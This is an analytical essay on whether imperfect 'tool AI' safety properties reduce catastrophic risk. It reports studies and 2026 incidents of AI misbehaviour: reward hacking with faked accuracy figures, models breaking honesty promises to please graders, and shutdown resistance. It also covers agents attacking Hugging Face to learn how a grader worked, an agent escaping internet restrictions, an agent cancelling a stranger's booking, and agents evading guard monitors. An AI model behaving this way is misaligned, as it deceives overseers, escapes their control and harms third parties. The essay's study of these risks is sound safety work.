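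The holist's best example is a terrorist who will attack a village of 2,000 people, then a town of 30,000, then a city of 400,000. Somebody could save the village, but nobody can save the town or the city. Saving the village would obviously be right, even though it would make the first successful attack larger. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne accept this, but reply that AI is less predictable. Preventing a small disaster might also remove a warning, or make AI seem safe and attract funding that brings the final disaster sooner. They agree that such cases require careful weighing.

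### Is failure certain?

The argument is much weaker if a barrier gives people some chance of avoiding disaster altogether. Suppose disaster is certain without the barrier and has a 50% chance of happening with it. The barrier then does harm only if the later disaster would be more than twice as bad as the earlier one.

Bottlenecking shows that no safeguard is perfect, but not that failure is certain. If the chance of disaster were 1% this year and halved every year after that, the chance of it ever happening would be less than 2%. If it stayed at 1% a year, disaster would become almost certain in the long run. The philosophers expect human fallibility to limit how far the risk can fall, which is plausible if the world keeps building more powerful systems forever.

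A LessWrong reader who had only skimmed the paper objected that it overlooks pausing or halting AI development, which the reader considered the central safety proposal. The paper does list a ban on some AI research among the policies its argument might support. But the comparison premise doesn't apply to a pause, because in the climbing analogy a pause is a safety measure that keeps the climber low.

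*AI Survival Stories*, by Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, considers four ways humanity might avoid disaster. Two involve a plateau in AI development. In another, AI becomes extremely powerful but developers succeed in aligning it with human values. Rory Svarc argues that the paper fails to show that extremely powerful AI would come into destructive conflict with people at all. This dispute is about human extinction, whereas certain failure requires only 10,000 deaths, so somebody could agree with Svarc and still expect a failure of that size.

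### Does an early failure end the climb?

The argument also depends on what people do after the first failure. Suppose AI passes through three levels of power, with the same chance of failure at each. A failure causes 1 unit of harm at the first level, 10 at the second and 100 at the third. The table compares a world that stops developing AI after its first failure with one that continues.

| Chance of failure at each level | Expected harm if development stops | Expected harm if development continues |
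|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 111 |
| 90% | 2.7 | 99.9 |
| 50% | 15.5 | 55.5 |
| 10% | 9.1 | 11.1 |
| 1% | 1.1 | 1.1 |

If development stops after a failure, barriers of moderate quality are the worst, because they often prevent the small failure that would have ended development but often let through the large one. If development continues after a failure, every improvement in the barriers reduces the harm.

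The contrast is sharper for a property that fails as capability rises. Suppose it cuts the chance of failure from 50% to 10% at the first two levels of capability but leaves it at 50% at the third. The property then raises expected harm from 15.5 to 41.5 if development stops after the first failure, but lowers it slightly, from 55.5 to 51.1, if development continues. A property that is nearly useless against catastrophe is therefore harmful only if the small failures it prevents would have led people to stop development.

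Recent events fall somewhere between these two worlds, although none came close to 10,000 deaths. Failures led OpenAI to slow its AI development and improve its safeguards, but not to stop. OpenAI restructured its research systems and strengthened its safeguards after its agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026. In September, it paused training on its most capable models after an agent got past its internet restrictions. It also cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had been less honest about its actions than the previous model, as Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. But OpenAI hopes to train future models from the same base.

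Small failures therefore have some value as warnings, and a barrier that hides them can do harm. Developers can keep much of this value, without the damage, by recording every time a barrier stops something. Mowshowitz wants OpenAI to count attempted misbehaviour as an incident even when a safeguard prevents it.

### Tool properties as chalk

The comparison premise fits some tool properties badly. Chalk helps the climber go higher, but a short training horizon or a compulsory approval step usually makes an AI system less capable or slower. While developers keep these limits in place, the limits are more like a short rope that holds the climber near the ground. The premise is more plausible when a property reassures people enough to build a system they would otherwise have refused. It also applies if limited systems do the research that makes later systems powerful, as Karnofsky feared.

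Whether an imperfect safety property reduces risk can depend on why a developer has it. A company that keeps its agents myopic instead of giving them longer tasks has accepted a limit on what they can do. If it cites their myopia as a reason to give them access to a bank's computers, it is using the same property to justify taking more risk.

### Stating what a property is worth

Defenders of partial barriers can answer that false assurance comes from overstating a property, and that developers can avoid it by stating how much protection the property gives and when it fails. For example, a developer could say that its training gave a model no credit for rewards more than five steps away. It would explain that this discourages longer plans but does not prevent a single harmful answer, and that further training might undo the effect. The developer would also keep every other safeguard it would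 have used without the property.

In the earlier calculation, people believed a barrier left 10% of the risk when it actually left 50%, and harm rose to five times its original level. Correcting that belief brought harm back to the original level, a large improvement, but the barrier would still give no net protection if people accepted as much total risk as before. Accurate labels also require knowledge that developers often lack. Nobody has measured how often myopia or outcome indifference fails in the situations that matter most, so an honest label might have to give a range of 20% to 99%. The safest response to such a wide range is to take no more risk than one would without the property.

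Labelling a partial barrier accurately does not prevent postponement, because the barrier can still delay failure until the system is more powerful. The remedy is to require new evidence before each increase in power.

### What developers wrote in 2026

Researchers had proposed safety cases for advanced AI before the incidents of 2026. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) argued that developers should be able to explain why their systems are safe enough to develop or deploy. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documents before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. OpenAI described full safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and admitted that it would be hard to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

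The guidelines include some protection against the complacency behind the Nimrod safety case. According to Mowshowitz's outline, they include written dissents, approval by senior leaders including the head of safety, and an account of the remaining risk. Developers are also supposed to track whether a model recognises that it is being tested, as The Indian Express reports in *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. But the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not the use of the finished model. Mowshowitz calls them a good list to aim for, but doubts that following all of it would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system.

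By November, OpenAI said it had introduced safety cases, and it was fairly open about the limits of particular barriers. It wrote that it couldn't yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm, and that the Hugging Face attack had shown why it shouldn't rely on isolation alone. It therefore trains its frontier models without live internet access and monitors them in most settings. From these statements, readers can learn which barriers to doubt, but to apply the break-even rule they would also need to know how often each barrier fails against a model trying to get past it.

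Outside assessors may supply some of that evidence. OpenAI signed agreements with four of them on 16 November, as Mowshowitz describes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. One of the four, Apollo Research, will have six people working inside the company for four months. Among other things, they will examine whether training gave models an incentive to subvert their developers' control. Such evidence would help in judging tool properties because it concerns what training rewarded, not only how a model behaved in tests.

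Apollo will publish its conclusions, its limitations and the questions it couldn't assess. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, but may not ask it to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Mowshowitz welcomes the arrangement but thinks it falls short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised. The Nimrod project also had an independent participant, the defence company QinetiQ, so an outsider's presence doesn't guarantee that anyone will find the danger.

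OpenAI has also proposed a similar remedy for postponement. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek news report, companies would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before a model passes each set level of capability. The test for the first level would focus on whether people can still monitor the model. The proposal does not specify who would enforce the limits.

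The proposed measure of capability is also incomplete. It relies mainly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, and partly on other tests. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and doesn't capture improvements from step-by-step reasoning. A model could therefore become much more capable while its perplexity stayed the same. Unless the other tests detected the change, nobody would ask for new evidence that the model's safeguards still worked.

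## What the properties are worth compared with agents trained for outcomes

How much a partial safety property is worth depends on what developers would build without it. Critics of tool AI often compare a real tool with a perfect one, and the real tool loses. But nobody can buy a perfect tool, so a company has to compare the systems it could actually use:

**value of a property = expected harm from the system that would otherwise do the work − expected harm from the system with the property**

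Suppose a company's programmers, working without AI, would cause one serious software fault a year. They would cause two if they applied a predictor's suggestions, and an unsupervised agent trained for outcomes would cause six. Using the predictor prevents four faults a year if the company would otherwise have used the agent, but adds one if the programmers would otherwise have worked without AI.

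The comparison also has to hold the amount of work constant. If the agent does three times as much maintenance as the predictor and causes six faults to the predictor's two, their fault rates are the same. The agent should also have the safeguards the company would have given it, because a property adds no safety by preventing harm that a simple filter would have prevented anyway.

### Models before and after outcome training

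One worry about outcome-based reinforcement learning is that it produces instrumental goals. These are intermediate aims, such as avoiding shutdown or gathering resources, that would help with almost any final aim. *Evaluating the Paperclip Maximizer* (He et al., 2025) examines whether models trained this way are more likely to pursue such goals, and introduces a test of 76 prompts. In one prompt, the model manages a project that has fallen behind and must write a daily report for a boss who may replace it.

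Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026), in *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, used these prompts to follow OLMo-3-7B-Think, an open language model, through its training. The model first imitated example answers, then learned from pairs of better and worse answers, and finally was trained by reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program could check, as in mathematics and coding.

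| Stage of training | Responses showing instrumental reasoning |
|---|---|
| After imitating examples | 25.0% |
| After learning from paired answers | 38.2% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 200 | 46.1% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 800 | 22.4% |
| End of reinforcement learning | 11.8% |

Outcome training therefore ended with fewer worrying responses than it began with. A 32-billion-parameter version also improved, from 35.5% worrying responses after imitation to 22.4% at the end. The decline is probably real, although the paper gives slightly different significance figures in its abstract and main text. The height of the peak is less certain because an AI model judged the responses, and a second AI judge agreed with it on only 55% of them at step 200, compared with 88% at the end.

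The result is evidence against the idea that any outcome training makes a model seek power. It is much weaker evidence about an agent that developers reward for the outcome of a week-long task. As Alparslan and colleagues point out, rewarding correct mathematical answers gives a model little direct incentive to acquire resources or preserve itself. The test also measures only what the model writes, and training may have made the model less likely to express power-seeking reasoning without removing the underlying tendency.

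*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) reports a more worrying trend from a different test. Researchers from Apollo Research and OpenAI took an early and a late checkpoint from a reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3 model. They trained copies of each on invented documents about the grader, the automated process that scores the model's work. One set of documents claimed that the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty, and the other claimed the reverse. Each copy then had to choose between keeping a promise of honesty and breaking it to complete a coding task.

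| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when the grader supposedly rewarded completion | Broke the promise when the grader supposedly rewarded honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

With more outcome training, the model's behaviour depended far more on what it believed the grader would reward. This is direct evidence that outcome indifference weakened, since a model that breaks a promise to get a better score is not indifferent to that score. But the experiment compared checkpoints with less and more reinforcement learning, and included none from before it began. The checkpoints also had no safety training, so deployed models may behave better.

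### Cheating on long jobs

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) compares two DeepSeek models that share an architecture and pretraining. After pretraining, DeepSeek-V3 learned mainly from examples, while R1-Zero went straight to reinforcement learning. On multi-step tasks that required software tools, V3 took an illegitimate shortcut in 0.6% of cases and R1-Zero in 13.9%. In one task, R1-Zero was supposed to train a small statistical model. Instead, it read the checking program, worked out that the program never opened the model file, and submitted an empty file with invented accuracy figures.

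The two models differ in everything that happened after pretraining, so reinforcement learning may not explain the whole gap. Thaman also tested Claude Opus 4.5, which was trained with reinforcement learning among other methods. It took no shortcuts on the standard jobs and completed more of them than any other model. On harder versions, it took shortcuts 1.2% of the time. So outcome training doesn't always produce frequent cheating, though even models that rarely cheated did so slightly more often when the jobs were harder to do honestly.

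Small differences in earlier training can also distort such comparisons. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), models first learned from about 15,600 worked examples, of which only 1.2% showed cheating. The cheating examples greatly increased cheating in most of these models during later reinforcement learning, whereas most models that skipped this step cheated little. Clean comparisons are also getting harder because most major model families now include outcome training. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) used two small models from late 2024, to avoid earlier reinforcement learning that could have hidden or changed the effect under study.

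Evidence on resistance to shutdown is weaker still. Schlatter and colleagues told models partway through a series of questions that asking for the next one would shut them down. Some leading models got around the shutdown and kept answering, but *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) argues that most results from the other twelve models count against widespread resistance. The experiment didn't compare training methods, so it can't show whether outcome training causes the resistance.

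There is fairly good evidence that some outcome training makes models cheat more and pay more attention to their graders, but little evidence so far that it makes them seek power. A company that chooses a predictor over an agent can reasonably expect less cheating. The reasons to hope that the predictor is also less likely to resist control are mostly theoretical.

Ordinary precautions reduce the predictor's advantage. When Thaman restricted access to files and made the checks stricter, the rate of shortcuts across all models fell from 6.5% to 0.8%. If the same proportional reduction applied to both DeepSeek models, the gap between them would shrink from 13.3 percentage points to about 1.6. But these precautions address known shortcuts, and Thaman expects them to become less effective as models find subtler ones.

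### What the Hugging Face attack can show

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face shows how far persistent agents can go. According to Lu and Bengio, OpenAI had given agents security puzzles that required them to retrieve secret codes. The agents found a way to calculate the codes without solving the puzzles, then attacked Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the grader worked and make their answers look legitimate. The grader checked only whether each code was correct, so they didn't need to disguise their answers. About 700 of roughly 1,200 agents took part, and some risked failing their own puzzles to gather information for the others.

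A system with strong tool properties would not have carried out this attack, which took many steps, aimed at a result and had nobody's approval. But one incident isn't enough to tell how much the agents' training contributed. The agents were given hacking puzzles, a shared software service let supposedly separate agents exchange messages, and OpenAI failed to recognise the significance of warning signs in May. Any of these may have been necessary for the attack. Models without outcome training might have behaved better in the same environment, or they might have been too weak to break in. To tell the difference, researchers would have to run equally capable models with different training in the same environment many times.

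A smaller incident shows more clearly how human mediation can help. Lu and Bengio describe an Australian who asked his personal agent whether it could move him up from fourth place on the waiting list for a gym class. The agent found that the booking system let it cancel other people's reservations, and it removed the person at the front. The user immediately asked it to undo this, but it couldn't. If the agent had reported what it found instead of acting on it, he would probably have told it to leave the other person's booking alone.

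### Why users may not keep the tool

In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, Gwern argues that tools will be less useful and less intelligent than agents. If so, most users would eventually give up a tool's safety for an agent's better performance.

Keeping a person involved can make an AI system less useful. If the person accounts for half the time a job requires, even an infinitely fast system can only double the job's speed, so more of the system's speed is wasted as it improves. People may also start to make the results worse. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* describes chess contests in which people played with computer help. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves themselves and used the computer to catch blunders. Later, people left most of the play to the computers but still added a great deal by choosing among moves that several programs suggested. By about 2007, human mistakes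 increasingly decided games, including some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square.

On intelligence, Gwern argues that choosing actions helps a system learn. For example, a predictor of drug effects is limited to the trials in its data, while an agent can run the trial that would teach it most. Gwern adds that an agent can always behave like a tool by declining to act, so the best agent should be at least as capable as the best tool, provided it has enough data to learn when acting helps.

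Gwern's argument shows that agents can match tools in capability, but not that they have a large advantage in every job. A translator who wants a good first draft may gain little from a system that can also send emails. The argument also leaves out the harm from accidents, as a user would if that harm fell on somebody else. Gwern accepts that regulation and fear of disasters may slow the move to agents, but expects the pressure towards them to remain.

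Measurements suggest that the loss in performance depends heavily on the method. Models trained with MONA's short-sighted method, for example, miss strategies whose value no overseer can see in advance. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) reports coding experiments in which a model learned to exploit a faulty grader, and did so in 49.8% of cases under one set of instructions. Researchers reduced the cheating by penalising the model more heavily for departing from its original behaviour, but its accuracy then stayed within three percentage points of the untrained model's. Another training method, called PPR, suppressed cheating and kept the gains in accuracy. With Thaman's precautions, the share of jobs that models completed fell only from 83.2% to 82.8%.

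A safer method may give up less performance than it appears to. In one experiment in *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), models answered questions about charts and earned rewards only for the format of their answers. Their reward rose 4.7-fold, but their accuracy rose only 1.1-fold. A developer who looked only at the reward would greatly overestimate the performance lost by forgoing this training.

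### When users turn a predictor into an agent

Customers can remove a tool's safety properties even if its developer preserves them. For example, a customer can write a short program that repeatedly queries a predictor for the next action, carries it out and feeds back the result. This loop immediately removes human mediation. The predictor may still have no preference about the outcome, but the whole system now pursues whatever goal the customer gave it.

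In the software example, the agent caused six faults a year and the predictor two. If half of the companies using the predictor put it in such a loop, and the loop was as dangerous as the agent, these companies would average four faults a year across the whole group, and the property would lose half its value. The loop might be somewhat safer than the agent, because nobody has trained the predictor to get results by any means. Even so, a developer should count the protection only for as long as users are likely to keep it.

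A tool might even recommend that it be made into an agent. *Tools want to become agents* describes asking a tool for the best plan to achieve a goal with the resources its owner has. The tool is one of those resources, and perhaps the most powerful, so the best plan may be to let it act. Developers also have reasons to build agents. According to If Anyone Builds It's *Aren’t AIs just tools?*, agents make business sense and users want them.

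### Karnofsky's prediction after 14 years

Karnofsky wrote in his 2012 critique that tools should be "our default picture" of how artificial general intelligence would work. West (2023), in *Can we evaluate the "tool versus agent" AGI prediction?*, asked readers of the Effective Altruism Forum whether Karnofsky or his critics had been right about this prediction.

The replies disagreed, partly about how agentic the language models of the time were. JP Addison thought both sides had been fairly wrong, because single systems had become far more general than supporters of tools expected while remaining "extremely non-agentic". Another commenter, Habryka, doubted that the models were so non-agentic, because they predicted the writing of humans, who are agents, and because many users had talked to Sydney, a chatbot that tried to persuade them not to shut it down.

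Daniel Kokotajlo expected AI development to lead to agents unless people coordinated to prevent it. He said he would count himself "very wrong" if, five years later and without such coordination, the most advanced systems were still basically autocomplete, unable to take long series of actions on their own or to keep learning while in use.

The five years end in 2028, but much of the answer was clear by 2026. Agents were taking long series of actions on their own, in tests such as the Hugging Face puzzles and in everyday jobs such as booking a gym class. Anthropic had also stopped making manual approval the default in its coding agent. Karnofsky was right that very capable systems could work as tools, and people still use them to answer questions, but his critics predicted more accurately where developers would take the technology.

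### A predictor that judges an agent's actions

If most users want agents, developers can still keep the tool properties in one part of the system. Bengio and colleagues proposed in 2025 that a non-agentic predictor could serve as a guardrail on an agent's actions, help scientists, and help researchers build more powerful AI safely.

Lu and Bengio give the example of an agent that proposes installing a software patch. The predictor estimates how likely the patch is to fix the security flaw, interrupt an essential service or create a new flaw. The software compares these estimates with limits that people have set, then allows the patch, requires more checks or refers the decision to a person.

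Using the Scientist AI predictor to guard an agent keeps much of the agent's usefulness, because a person no longer has to approve every step. It also preserves indifference to outcomes in the guard, where a bias would be especially dangerous. A guard rewarded when jobs succeed would have an incentive to underestimate their risks, but consequence-invariant training would give the predictor no such incentive.

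The agent, however, may still search for a way past the guard. Suppose the guard wrongly allows 5% of dangerous actions, and the agent can try 20 dangerous ways to finish a job. If the guard's errors are independent, the chance that it allows at least one is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. If a person stops the agent after the first block, the chance is 5%. Training the agent with the guard in place would be riskier still, because reinforcement learning would favour the dangerous actions that the guard fails to recognise.

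The guard must also understand what the agent is doing. If Scientist AI is much less capable than ordinary models, as Dung and Mai expect, it may fail to foresee the effects of a stronger agent's plan. An attacker might also hide misleading instructions in the material the predictor reads, and Bengio and colleagues exclude such attacks from their safety argument. A safe predictor can therefore reduce the risk from an agent, but it doesn't guarantee that the two are safe together.

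### What would remain with perfect properties

Even a perfectly short-sighted and indifferent system that acted only through people could help someone do harm. If a terrorist asks it how to make a poison, the terrorist decides whether to use the answer, so refusing such requests requires a separate safeguard. The system could also make mistakes, such as recommending an unsafe bridge design because its data contained no similar bridge.

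RobertM, a commenter in the discussion of West's question, raised a more general objection. He argued that the danger lies in plans good enough to steer the future towards a narrow target, and that it hardly matters whether the AI or a person carries them out. But a person's involvement does matter when people can understand a plan and reject it, so the objection is strongest for plans that work but that nobody can evaluate.

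Harm can also build up without any single system aiming at it. A news feed that ranks posts by how likely people are to click on them may make its readers more extreme, even though the program doesn't select posts for that effect. Better predictions of clicks wouldn't necessarily make the problem worse. But if the company keeps whichever version earns the most over several years, that selection steers society, as in the dispute over Google Maps.

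Whether such steering could become a catastrophe depends on how well people can correct it. Tools that predict well should help governments and companies notice harm and respond to it. But they may help more with goals that are easy to measure, such as revenue, than with goals that are hard to measure, such as a healthy democracy. Organisations that pursue measurable goals could then gain influence over those that don't, even if every tool answered every question honestly.

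Tools may also speed up the arrival of dangerous agents. *LLMs as a planning overhang* argues that language models can be largely harmless themselves and still give later agents a ready-made ability to plan. It suggests that it might therefore be better to speed up work on agents and slow down work on planning tools, so that powerful agents arrive before the tools can give them too much planning ability. That would give up present protection for an uncertain benefit, and it makes sense only if people will build dangerous agents anyway and the early ones would be weak enough to control. By 2026 developers were already building agents on language models, so it was largely too late to follow this advice.
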